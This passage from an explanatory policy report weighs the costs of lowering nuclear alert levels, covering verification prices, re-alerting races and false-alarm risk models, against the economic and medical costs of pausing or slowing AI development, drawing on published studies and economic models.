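Edenburn and Trost conclude that the three cheapest methods are the most promising, and that their prices are close enough that the choice should depend on other qualities. Aircraft are the cheapest, but a reload they miss may stay hidden permanently, while an inspector who reads a door sensor will find the evidence months later. Unattended sensors monitor continuously, but they were the least proven against false alarms, breakdowns and tampering. Sensors read by inspectors look like the safest of the three, and the extra $1.5 million a year is trivial compared with the cost of the missiles.

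For warheads taken out of silos, even round-the-clock patrols would cost $45 million a year. This undercuts part of Bailey and Barish's case, their warning that verifying some de-alerting measures would be extraordinarily expensive and would need full-time inspectors on site. Spare warheads are no use in a silo missile while the silo door stays shut, which weakens their other objection, that nobody could prove there were no hidden spares.

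Door sensors wouldn't detect a crew re-arming the missile at the safety switch, because crews can reach the switch through a separate hatch without opening the main door. This makes the safety switch, the cheapest way to add delay, much harder to verify than the expensive method.

### The price of an hour

The price of verified delay is the yearly cost of monitoring divided by the hours that reloading takes. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since the late 1990s, so the warhead inspections would cost about $40 million a year today and the unattended sensors about $7.2 million. The reloading time depends on how many missiles Russia would need.

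| Missiles reloaded | Hours needed | Warhead inspections, per hour | Unattended sensors, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First missile | 12 | $3.3m | $600,000 |
| 30 missiles | 90 | $440,000 | $80,000 |
| All 154 | 462 | $87,000 | $16,000 |

Each price is for one hour of delay, maintained for one year. The first row is the relevant one for an accidental or mistaken launch, because a single missile is enough to cause a disaster. A government that fears a large surprise attack would use the lower rows. Doubling the old prices is a crude adjustment, since wages and the prices of aircraft and electronics have not all risen at the same rate.

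Even the highest of these figures is small for a nuclear budget. At the same cost per silo, unattended sensors on all 400 American missiles would cost about $19 million a year, or 0.2% of the Congressional Budget Office's $9.2 billion figure for silo missiles in 2025. But this covers only checking the delay. The delay itself comes from removing the warheads, and Edenburn and Trost's figures don't include removal, storage or guards. They also leave out the first check that the warheads are gone, because every method needs it. And because the missiles were awaiting destruction, nobody had to pay to keep them ready to return to service.

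The price can't simply be applied to other weapons. *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles*, another Sandia paper, explains that silo missiles are the easiest to monitor because everyone already knows where they are. A sensor that reports from a truck-mounted missile could give away its position and make it easier to destroy. For submarines, the paper describes monitoring as extremely difficult and perhaps impossible without the same risk. Russia could accept sensors on every silo and still have other missiles ready to fire within minutes, so the 12 hours would apply to only part of its force.

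A low price per hour is not always a good sign. If reloading a missile took 24 hours instead of 12, the same sensors would cost half as much per hour in the table's first row, but a government under attack would have to wait twice as long to use the missile.

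## The readiness cost of lower nuclear alert

Monitoring costs little compared with the expected harm from even a tiny change in the risk of war. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 100 million people, and lowering alert levels raised the yearly chance of an attack by one in a million. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, or $1 billion at $10 million per statistical life. That is about 50 times the yearly cost of sensors on every American silo missile. Opponents of de-alerting think it adds much more risk than that. Supporters think it makes war less likely overall, because it prevents launches on false alarms.

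### Why unready weapons may invite attack

A country deters attack by convincing its enemies that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. Weapons can survive by being hard to destroy, hard to find or quick to launch. American silo missiles can't move or hide, so Bailey and Barish consider their readiness critical. If these missiles needed a day to prepare, an enemy that had secretly kept some weapons ready, or that readied its own faster, could destroy them on the ground. Warheads in storage would be even more exposed, because they would probably sit in a few depots that a handful of weapons could destroy.

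The temptation to re-alert would be strongest in a crisis. Each government would fear that the other was about to re-alert, and whichever finished first would briefly be able to strike with less fear of retaliation. A government might also put off re-alerting because re-alerting looks like preparing to attack, and its weapons would then deter nobody. Bailey and Barish expect a race in peacetime too, as both militaries practise re-alerting and perhaps compromise safety to get faster.

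As a candidate, Barack Obama promised to work with Russia to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert". According to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, his administration concluded in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review that lower alert could give an adversary a reason to attack before re-alerting was complete, and nearly all American silo missiles stayed on alert.

### The reply

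Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, call the re-alerting race a "straw man" because the United States and Russia already plan to raise readiness in a crisis. The United States would send more submarines to sea and load its bombers, and Russia would move truck-mounted missiles into the forests. Satellites would see much of this, and either side could take it for preparation to strike. Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that if a race to re-alert is dangerous, today's forces are just as dangerous.

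Today's race to launch is less dangerous than a race to re-alert would be. The loser today still has hundreds of warheads ready to launch, so the winner gains little by attacking. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, notes that even Blair, a leading advocate of de-alerting, has argued that forces already on alert would be stabilizing in a crisis.

The argument from submarines is better. A submarine at sea is very hard to find whether it can fire in ten minutes or ten hours. As long as enough of them are at sea, an attacker must expect retaliation, and the silo missiles don't have to be ready to launch quickly. Kristensen and McKinzie cite a 2012 Pentagon report to Congress that concluded even a much larger Russian force could do little to prevent American retaliation, mainly because of the submarines. Bailey and Barish's strongest objection here concerns submarines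 without warheads, which would have to come into port to collect them. It doesn't apply to a plan that de-alerts silo missiles and leaves the submarines armed.

Kristensen and McKinzie also argue that a race lasting three months would be much safer than one lasting three hours, because leaders would have time to think. That is true, but the length of the race depends on how the weapons were de-alerted. Blair calculated that crews could reverse the safety switches in the first silos after 2.5 hours, so the least burdensome form of de-alerting would produce the short race. The most dangerous moment comes when one side has enough weapons ready to disarm the other, which could be long before it has readied them all.

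In 1989, General Colin Powell warned that returning nuclear weapons to ships during a period of tension could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later he oversaw the removal of these weapons, and Kristensen and McKinzie find that none of the reductions in alert since then proved destabilising. Ford replies that the reductions mostly involved weapons neither country still needed, while powerful missile forces stayed on alert. The record is good evidence that partial de-alerting is safe in calm times, but there is no precedent for de-alerting everything.

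### A simulated attack and a simulated race

Few published studies had analysed the crises that opponents warn about, so Kristensen and McKinzie made their own calculations with the forces of 2012.

| Warheads | United States | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total strategic warheads | 2,694 | 2,547 |
| On alert | 921 | 893 |
| Needed to attack the other side's nuclear forces | 516 | 943 |
| Surviving a surprise attack if all forces were off alert | 88 | 37 |
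| On alert after a first phase of de-alerting | 660 | 700 |

In the fourth row, the extreme case, both countries have taken everything off alert, then one secretly re-alerts and fires two warheads at each of the other's silos. A silo with a 20% chance of surviving one warhead has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of surviving two. Kristensen and McKinzie gave Russian silos a quarter of American silos' chance of surviving such a strike. Using the Pentagon's software, they estimated that the 37 surviving Russian warheads, at 300 kilotons each, would cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities. On these figures, a surprise attack would be suicidal even against a country with nothing on alert.

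For the race itself they invented two countries, Red and Blue. Each has ten silo missiles with ten warheads apiece, all off alert. This is close to the worst arrangement possible, because a single missile can destroy several of the enemy's. In a crisis both rush to re-alert, and Blue, which finishes first, fires two missiles, putting two warheads on each Red silo and keeping 80 in reserve. Each Red missile has a 5% chance of surviving, so the chance that at least one survives is

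**1 − 0.95^10 = 40%**

and that one missile could destroy ten Blue cities. The result is sensitive to the 5%. If each missile's chance of survival were 2%, the chance of retaliation would be 18%, and at 10% it would be 65%.

Kristensen and McKinzie consider a 40% chance of losing ten cities an unacceptable risk for Blue, and for a government at peace it surely is. But a frightened government compares the risk of attacking with the risk of waiting. Suppose Blue would lose ten cities to either Red's retaliation or a Red first strike. Attacking then looks safer once Blue believes the chance that Red is about to strike is above 40%. Ford gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders knew that attacking the United States was very dangerous but expected certain defeat by economic strangulation if they didn't.

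### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated race calculates how many weapons survive an attack. It doesn't model time, so neither side re-alerts at a given speed, detects the other's preparations or decides whether to wait. It therefore can't show how likely either side is to attack, which determines the readiness cost.

It also assumes that every surviving missile will be fired. A missile that was off alert before the attack would still be off alert afterwards, and crews would have to cross a devastated country to reach it. Bailey and Barish point out that a second strike could destroy it first. The order to fire might also never arrive. As Ford describes it, Blair argues for de-alerting because a large attack would damage command and communications so badly that neither country could count on managing its retaliation, which puts pressure on both to launch on warning. If Blair is right,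 the figures of 88 and 37 warheads are too optimistic. However, they include only warheads in silos, so any armed submarine at sea would add to them.

Kristensen and McKinzie propose moving to zero alert in stages. Their plan starts with presidential statements, exchanges of military observers and joint work on verification. The United States and Russia would then take some missiles off alert and move the warheads to monitored central storage. Returning the warheads to the missiles would take days or weeks. For example, the United States could de-alert some 260 Minuteman missiles (which they describe as two-thirds of the force), and Russia could de-alert all its SS-19s, an older missile already due for retirement. The remaining forces would come off alert later, under a treaty.

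They describe this first phase as stabilising because it makes the two alert forces more equal, but they don't discuss a drawback. If Russia aims two warheads at each silo, emptying 260 silos reduces the number it needs for an attack on American forces from 943 to about 420, plus a few for the storage sites. Russia would have 700 warheads ready, whereas before the change it didn't have enough on alert. The submarines at sea would still deter such an attack, so the added risk is probably small.

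The benefit of the first phase may also be small, because a president who believed a false alarm could still launch 660 warheads within minutes. Most of the protection against a mistaken launch comes at the end of the plan, when no weapons are on alert, but the dispute about re-alerting is also hardest to settle for that phase. An estimate that combined the low risk of the first phase with the large benefit of the last would be wrong.

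### Two kinds of decision time

Both sides say they want to give leaders more time. Keith Payne, an adviser to US Strategic Command, told a Senate hearing in 2012 that silo missiles give the president the most time to consider options because they can launch promptly. A group that included General James Cartwright, a former head of the command, called this readiness a "severe constraint on presidential deliberation". Ford attributes the disagreement to the two sides measuring that time from different starting points.

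Supporters of de-alerting begin their argument at the moment sensors report incoming missiles. American officials would then have about 20 minutes between a threat briefing and the first impact of Russian land-based missiles. Sending and carrying out a launch order would take five to ten of those minutes, leaving perhaps ten for the decision. If American missiles took hours to prepare, the president would have to wait, and by the time they were ready it would be obvious whether any warheads had exploded.

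Opponents of de-alerting measure time from the start of the political crisis, days or weeks earlier. A president whose missiles are ready can leave them alone while diplomats talk, but one whose missiles are not ready must decide early whether to re-alert them, which could persuade the enemy that an attack is coming. Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on moving before Russia had finished mobilising, so one country's mobilisation practically meant war. De-alerting could therefore add hours of usable time at the end of a crisis but remove days from its beginning.

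Inspections don't solve this problem. If each side can see at once that the other is re-alerting, it will hurry to do the same. If it can't, it has a reason to keep some weapons secretly ready.

Some ways to gain time leave the missiles as they are. Ford recommends missile defences and better-protected command systems, so that a president could wait out an attack. Brown and Lewis recommend that the president order the military to plan on retaliating days after an attack, and to treat alert submarines as a means of gaining time to confirm what had happened. Nobody would have to put forces back on alert, so there would be no race to do so. But a president would still be able to launch within minutes and might do so by mistake.

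### When a quick launch would matter

In a 2018 law, Congress asked for a study of presidential decision time, which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried out. The resulting paper, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), identified three situations in which the United States might benefit from using nuclear weapons quickly.

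| Purpose | Time available | How likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deter further strikes after an enemy has used nuclear weapons, probably in a regional war | Hours or a few days, with no fixed deadline | Most likely of the three |
| Destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it uses them | Minutes or hours, often unclear | Most plausible against a smaller force such as North Korea's |
| Launch American missiles before an attack destroys them | Minutes | Least likely, most dangerous |

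De-alerting silo missiles would matter mainly in the last of these situations. If an enemy used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, armed submarines could respond in the hours or days available. So most of the readiness the United States would give up is for the case that Chambers and colleagues think least likely. They would answer that this case is unlikely partly because the missiles are ready to launch. An attacker can't be sure of destroying them in their silos, and a president with only minutes to decide may respond unpredictably.

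One study rates the chance of a massive American launch when no attack is under way as "extremely low", because officials have identified every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. The greater concern is that a president could misread events during a real war. The study recommends keeping the option of prompt launch and improving warning, communications and the training of advisers. These conclusions are expert judgement based on 33 interviews, a workshop and two exercises, and the study gives no probabilities.

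### How often a false alarm might start a war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, did estimate probabilities. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the events that must occur together. In calm times, a mistaken launch requires a serious false alarm, officers who pass it on as a probable attack, and a leader who decides to fire:

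**yearly rate = serious false alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leader as a probable attack × chance that the leader launches**

Barrett and colleagues add up such rates for different kinds of alarm and for both countries, then convert the total into a yearly probability, 1 − e^(−rate). At these low rates, the probability is almost the same as the total rate.

In the American alarm data for 1977 to 1983, a single sensor system set off between 43 and 255 reviews a year, while alarms serious enough for the next stage numbered either two a year or none. In a crisis, the model also counts an alarm from one system if nobody has explained it before the deadline for a decision. If staff need two minutes on average to explain an alarm and the leader has ten, about e^(−5) = 0.7% of alarms are still unexplained at the deadline. The model's most likely rate of crises is one in 50 years,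 which counts only the Cuban missile crisis. Each crisis in the model lasts 13 to 30 days.

The chance that a leader launches is much harder to estimate, since none ever has. Barrett and colleagues know of only one false alarm that led a leader to consider launching, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Bailey and Barish think the system worked as it should in that incident. The model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases that ended without a launch. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), which is a third after one case and a twelfth after ten. With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption.

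They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | If it can happen in calm or crisis | If it can happen only in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the range, 7% a year, is hard to believe. The model assumes that the same warning systems and procedures have been in place since about 1975. At 7% a year, the chance of no mistaken launch between then and 2026 would be 0.93^51, or about 2.5%. At the mean of 2% a year it would be 36%, which is compatible with the record. The bottom of the range, 0.02%, is also compatible with it, and a few more decades without a mistaken launch would not distinguish that rate from zero. The model also assumes that Russian systems behave like American ones and that the false-alarm rates of around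 1980 still apply.

Barrett and colleagues then tested two ways to lower the risk. If both countries kept their forces at lower alert half the time, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%, and if only one did so, it would fall to 0.7%. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from the other's coast, which would lengthen the missiles' flight, the median would fall to 0.3%. Moving the submarines adds warning time without making any weapon slower to launch, though each country would need to believe that the other's submarines had moved.

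Neither result includes any increase in the risk of attack. For part-time alert, the model is based on a suggestion by the analyst Pavel Podvig that countries lower their alert in secret. An enemy would then have to assume that the weapons were always ready, so it could never pick a good moment to strike. The model therefore excludes by assumption the danger that worries Bailey and Barish. The secrecy would also rule out inspections.

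### The break-even

De-alerting is worth its readiness cost if

**mistaken-launch risk removed × loss from a mistaken launch > attack risk added × loss from an attack**

The financial cost of lower alert is too small to affect how much added attack risk is worth accepting. If a planned attack and a mistaken launch would do equal damage, the most added attack risk worth accepting equals the mistaken-launch risk removed. If a planned attack would do twice as much damage, the acceptable added risk is half as large.

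The table shows the case where both countries spend half their time at lower alert, which halves the risk of a mistaken launch, and where losses are equal. The last column is also based on the assumptions that lower alert can provoke an attack only during a crisis and that there is one crisis every 50 years.

| Mistaken-launch risk today, per year | Largest acceptable added attack risk, per year | Same risk, per crisis |
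| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% (low, crisis only) | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.02% (low) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.9% (median) | 1 in 220 | About 1 in 4 |
| 7% (high) | 1 in 29 | No limit |

With the high figure, de-alerting would be worthwhile even if it led to an attack in every crisis, because crises are rare. (If there were three crises in 50 years, the break-even point would be an attack in slightly over half of them.) With the median, it is worthwhile unless it provokes an attack in about one crisis in four, which is more than most opponents of de-alerting would probably predict. With the low figures, even an added 1% risk of attack per crisis is too much, and nobody can rule out a risk of that size.

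There is no estimate of the added attack risk to compare with these limits. Kristensen and McKinzie calculated the effects of an attack, and Chambers and colleagues ranked situations by likelihood without giving numbers. The risk of inadvertent nuclear war, the side of the inequality that has been modelled, is also poorly known. The research organisation RAND found that the United States does not appear to have a consistent method for assessing it. Barrett and colleagues used Hellman's count of past crises, and Hellman tries to estimate the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war only to within about a factor of ten.

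Lowering alert levels could also reduce the risk of deliberate war. In 2012 the United States had more warheads on alert than it needed to attack Russia's nuclear forces, which gave a Russian leader who feared such an attack a reason to fire first. Taking some missiles off alert might have weakened that reason. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* warns that analysts often don't know whether a proposed measure would raise or lower the risk on balance.

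Experience won't show how often lower alert provokes an attack, because no crisis has ever occurred between two nuclear powers that had both given up high alert after relying on it. To show with 95% confidence that lower alert provokes an attack in fewer than 1 in 200 crises, analysts would need to observe about 600 crises without an attack, which would take 30,000 years at one crisis every 50 years.

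## Economic output forgone by slower AI

If AI speeds up economic growth, slowing AI would leave people poorer than they could have been. Lowering nuclear alert levels, by contrast, somewhat reduces a government's readiness but hardly affects anyone's income. The loss from slowing AI depends on how much growth AI would have added, how much of that growth the slowdown prevents, and whether the economy later catches up.

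### What a slowdown would stop

A government could stop companies from training more capable models, restrict the deployment of existing models, or discourage investment in chips and data centres. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) imagines a pause that stops only the training of more advanced models, while anyone can download a model as good as today's best. Companies could still adapt the model to particular jobs, improve the software around it, run their data centres more efficiently and reorganise work to make better use of it. Guthmann asks how much growth would be lost for each year of such a pause, and had found no good analysis of this.

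Falling prices are one reason to expect existing AI to keep spreading. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

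But Luna was a new model, so a ban on all training would have prevented that saving. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to show that the price of using the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while the price of a given quality of model fell by about 52%. Most of the decline therefore came from newer models replacing older ones. A pause only on models more capable than today's best would let companies keep training small, cheap ones, so it would preserve much more of the price decline than a ban on all training.

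The decline in prices would probably still slow. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. During a pause, no new levels would appear and the existing ones would age. Users' costs may also fall less than test prices do. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models generate much more text per task.

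Cancelled investment is easy to count twice. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a pause halved this spending, society would lose the output that the extra data centres would have made possible, plus whatever workers and factories failed to produce while they were idle. An analyst should not add the cancelled investment to these losses, because the electricians and chip factories could do other work.

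### What AI has added so far

The best evidence on what AI adds to output comes from software, where its use is most advanced. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes to code) but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

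The 30% figure excludes the newest tools, unsupervised agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that these agents can't release software themselves, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases.

Demirer and his co-authors blame human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide whether to launch it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that code and review matter equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

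**software released = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)**

If code and review capacity both start at 1, doubling the code raises releases by 21%. Unlimited code would raise them by only 26%, because the reviewers can't keep up.

If the next models only write code faster, a pause would therefore cost the software industry very little. If they can also review and launch it, they would remove the bottleneck, and a pause would postpone a much larger gain. Companies could partly ease the bottleneck without better models, for example by moving staff from writing code to checking it. These percentages don't convert directly into economic growth, because the study covers mostly public code, leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and concerns only one industry.

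### A one-year delay

Nobody can measure the effect of future AI on economic growth, so estimates usually assume a figure. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 3% a year and a pause delays that increase by one year, output at the end of that year is about 1% lower than it would have been without the pause. The total cost depends on how long output stays lower.

If the gap is permanent, the economy loses 1% of its output every year. Output grows by 3% a year, so the loss grows too, but a discount rate of 5% shrinks it faster. The present value of each year's loss is about 2% smaller than that of the year before, so the total is

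**0.01 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5 years of output**

If the gap closes evenly over five years, output is 0.5% too low on average during that time. The cost is 5 × 0.5% = 2.5% of one year's output, a twentieth as much.

An intermediate possibility is that AI has a limited amount to add, say ten years of faster growth before the economy returns to 2%. With a one-year delay, the boom starts and ends a year late, and the gap in output closes when the delayed boom ends, without anyone having to work faster.

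| After the delay | Cost, share of one year's output | Cost for the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gap never closes | 50% | $15.3 trillion |
| The boom would have lasted ten years and ends a year late | About 9% | $2.8 trillion |
| Catch-up closes the gap over five years | 2.5% | $765 billion |

The last column assumes 340 million people and $90,000 of output per person. The gap that opens during the year of delay adds another 0.5% to each percentage.

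Catch-up is plausible if researchers keep having ideas and companies keep buying chips during the pause, ready to use when it ends. A permanent gap is more plausible if progress depends on experience that people can gain only by building and using more advanced systems. Assuming a permanent gap also makes the result extremely sensitive to the discount rate. At 4% the cost doubles to a full year's output, and at the British government's new rate of 3% it is infinite, because the losses grow as fast as discounting shrinks them. An infinite cost for a one-year delay is a good reason to distrust the assumption of a permanent gap. The five-year figure hardly changes with the discount rate.

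All these costs are lower if the pause stops only part of the gain. If existing models still supply 60% of the extra growth as they spread and become cheaper, a training pause creates a gap of 0.4% instead of 1%, and each cost in the table falls by 60%.

### A two-year pause in the stock market

In May 2026, the investor Peter McCluskey forecast on his blog, Bayesian Investor, how a pause in AI development would affect share prices. In his scenario, job losses and accidents alarm governments in late 2027. An international agency then limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, with a threshold close to the level of the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI's capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed. After the pause, regulation allows half the progress that would otherwise occur.

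| Companies | Change at once | Change after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers of the most advanced AI | −69% | −64% |
| Chip makers | −56% | −50% |
| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Owners of the largest data centres | −34% | −24% |
| The rest of the S&P 500 | −12% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 as a whole | −27.8% | −17.6% |

McCluskey assumes that part of the first drop happens because investors briefly overreact and some who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell. Interest rates also end up lower with a pause, at about 7% in 2029 instead of 11%, which helps companies outside AI.

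The length of the pause has little effect on the immediate fall in market value, which is 27.5% for one year, 27.8% for two and 29.6% for four. On a market that McCluskey values at $72 trillion, a one-year pause would erase $19.8 trillion, and a second year would add only about $0.2 trillion. If that is right, a government that has already shocked investors with a one-year pause could extend it at little further cost. The share of AI's near-term value that depends on new training matters more. The fall is 22.2% when that share is a quarter and 31.2% when it is 80%.

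The revenue forecast behind these figures includes no catch-up after the pause. AI companies take in $1.8 trillion less during the two-year pause, but $175 trillion less in 2040 alone, because regulation is still slowing progress. McCluskey puts the present value of all the lost revenue at $112 trillion. Nearly all of that comes from slower growth after 2029, so it is mostly the cost of lasting regulation and a poor estimate of the cost of a two-year pause. The results also imply an impossible loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, almost 12 times the value of the entire S&P 500 in the scenario.

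McCluskey calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary. One is that GDP growth without a pause rises to 30% a year by 2040, which is meant as a guess about what investors would expect in 2028. The fall in share prices is also not a separate loss of output, because it reflects profits that investors no longer expect, and those profits are already part of the forgone output. The forecast is more useful for its original purposes of protecting McCluskey's own investments and judging how strongly people would oppose a pause.

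### The value of slightly faster progress

Some opponents of a pause start from the value of ordinary economic progress. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy, an economist at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimated what Americans would gain if growth in income per person rose from 2% to 2.1% for one year, then returned to 2%. The calculation had two parts.

The extra 0.1% is worth $90 per person per year. It doesn't disappear when growth slows down again, because later growth starts from a higher level. The average American is about 40 and may work for another 25 years, so

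**$90 × 25 years × 340 million people = $765 billion**

Clancy also assumed that health improves in step with technology. American life expectancy normally rises by about 0.1 years a year, and 5% faster progress would add another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 per year of life, the lowest of the US health department's values, the extra days are worth $479 billion, which brings the total to about $1.2 trillion. The department's highest value, $1.5 million, would raise the health part alone to almost $2.6 trillion.

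These shortcuts leave out discounting and everyone not yet born. Clancy's *What is progress worth?* describes a fuller model, which calculates the yearly cash payments that would leave people as well off as the faster progress would, and how much money the government would need today to fund them. With the standard settings, it also gives $1.2 trillion.

Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, argued in a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier* (2026) that if such a small boost is worth a trillion dollars, a pause would sacrifice an enormous amount, leave more people in absolute poverty and cause needless deaths by delaying medical advances. Krier allowed that a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but wanted a high standard of evidence.

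The comparison is fair about the size of the stakes. If AI would add a whole percentage point to growth, ten times Clancy's boost, losing one year of it would cost $7.65 trillion in income by the same method. But Clancy's method assumes that the difference in income lasts for the rest of people's working lives. If the economy catches up within five years, the delay costs $765 billion, the same amount that Clancy's smaller boost is worth in income.

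A more serious problem is that the estimate includes the benefits of faster progress but none of the dangers. That makes sense for better clinical trials or cheaper housing, but not for a measure meant to reduce a danger. Clancy's earlier paper, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), found strongly positive returns to science if one sets aside the remote possibility that new technology ends civilisation. Once that possibility is included, whether faster science is desirable depends on which forecasts of extinction one believes and how much one values the distant future.

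Even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe can justify the output lost to a delay. Suppose a catastrophe would end all production for good. A delay that leaves output 1% lower forever is then worth its cost if it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point, since each is equivalent to 1% of all future output. If the economy catches up within five years, a cut of 0.05 percentage points is enough. Krier's demand for strong evidence applies here too, because nobody has shown that a year's pause would lower the risk by either amount.

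### Growth against extinction

Lost output is a poor measure of the harm from extinction, because people value being alive for more than what they buy. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) directly compares lost growth with the risk of extinction. It considers an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as it runs but could kill everyone in any given year. If society switches the AI off, both the growth and the danger end.

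In the main example, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Society should keep the AI running until

**value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth from AI ÷ yearly extinction risk**

The right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. The left side starts at 6, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. The left side rises as people get richer, because a second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, while an early death takes away more. How quickly it reaches 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with γ (gamma).

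| Value of extra consumption | Run the AI for | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every doubling adds the same (γ = 1) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Every doubling adds half as much as the last (γ = 2) | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| Every doubling adds a quarter as much (γ = 3) | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

The same growth and danger can thus justify accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction or almost none. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the right side would be 5, and society should never turn the AI on, for any value of γ.

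The difference is even larger if AI could make people almost infinitely rich. With γ = 1, life can improve without limit as people get richer, so a big enough boom justifies nearly any risk. With γ = 2, even unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life by only a sixth, from 6 to 7 in units of today's consumption. If people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now, the largest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth is one in seven. Longer lives would change this trade, because additional years don't lose value the way additional consumption does.

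Jones models how long society should use AI but doesn't include the option of waiting for a safer version, which is easy to add. Suppose society waits a year at today's level of consumption and discounts the future at 5%. With γ = 1, the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the total chance of extinction from 33.0% to 32.6%. With γ = 2, a reduction from 4.42% to 4.35% is enough. γ greatly affects how long society should use AI, but in both cases a small improvement in safety justifies a year's delay. The model can't show whether waiting would bring that improvement.

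### Adopting slowly in order to learn

Jones assumes the size of the danger is known. In practice people would learn more about it over time, which is a further reason to go slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which one sector after another can adopt a new technology while society learns whether it is harmful. They find that adoption should start slowly and usually speed up as the evidence improves.

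As with the approval of Golden Rice, the case for waiting is strongest when the decision can't be undone. Suppose that using AI in some industry brings $1 billion a year, which has a present value of $20 billion at a 5% discount rate. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance it will do $5 billion of damage every year, and that a year is enough to find out whether it will.

| | Adopt now | Wait a year, then adopt if safe |
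| --- | --- | --- |
| The industry can never go back | $20bn − 10% × $100bn = $10bn | 90% × $19bn = $17.1bn |
| The industry can stop after a year | 90% × $20bn − 10% × $4bn = $17.6bn | 90% × $19bn = $17.1bn |

The industry should start now and accept the risk of one bad year if it can stop later. Otherwise, waiting is worth $7 billion more than starting now. A simple estimate of forgone output would include only the $1 billion lost during the year of waiting.

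Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. In Krier's argument, by contrast, a more productive technology always makes delay more expensive. A more powerful AI produces more each year, but it can also do more harm if it turns out to be dangerous.

Companies would adopt AI too quickly if left alone, because they receive the profits but don't pay for all the damage. A uniform rule or tax helps but usually isn't enough, since mistakes may do far more harm in some industries than in others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best combination may be a tax on machine learning plus restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

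This argument is about deployment and supports a training pause only indirectly. Much of what society learns about AI's dangers comes from using it, so banning all deployment would remove some of the evidence the delay was supposed to produce. A training pause that let existing models spread through low-risk industries would continue to produce that evidence and would give up less output.

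## Lives and medical benefits forgone by slower AI

If advanced AI would cure diseases and slow ageing, some people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived long enough to benefit. Their loss is permanent, whereas an economy can catch up after a delay. The most detailed estimate of this loss is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by Bostrom (2026), a philosopher best known for warning about the dangers of AI. He examines when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, or 5.2 million a month. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

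The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says a full answer would have to include them.

### Now or never

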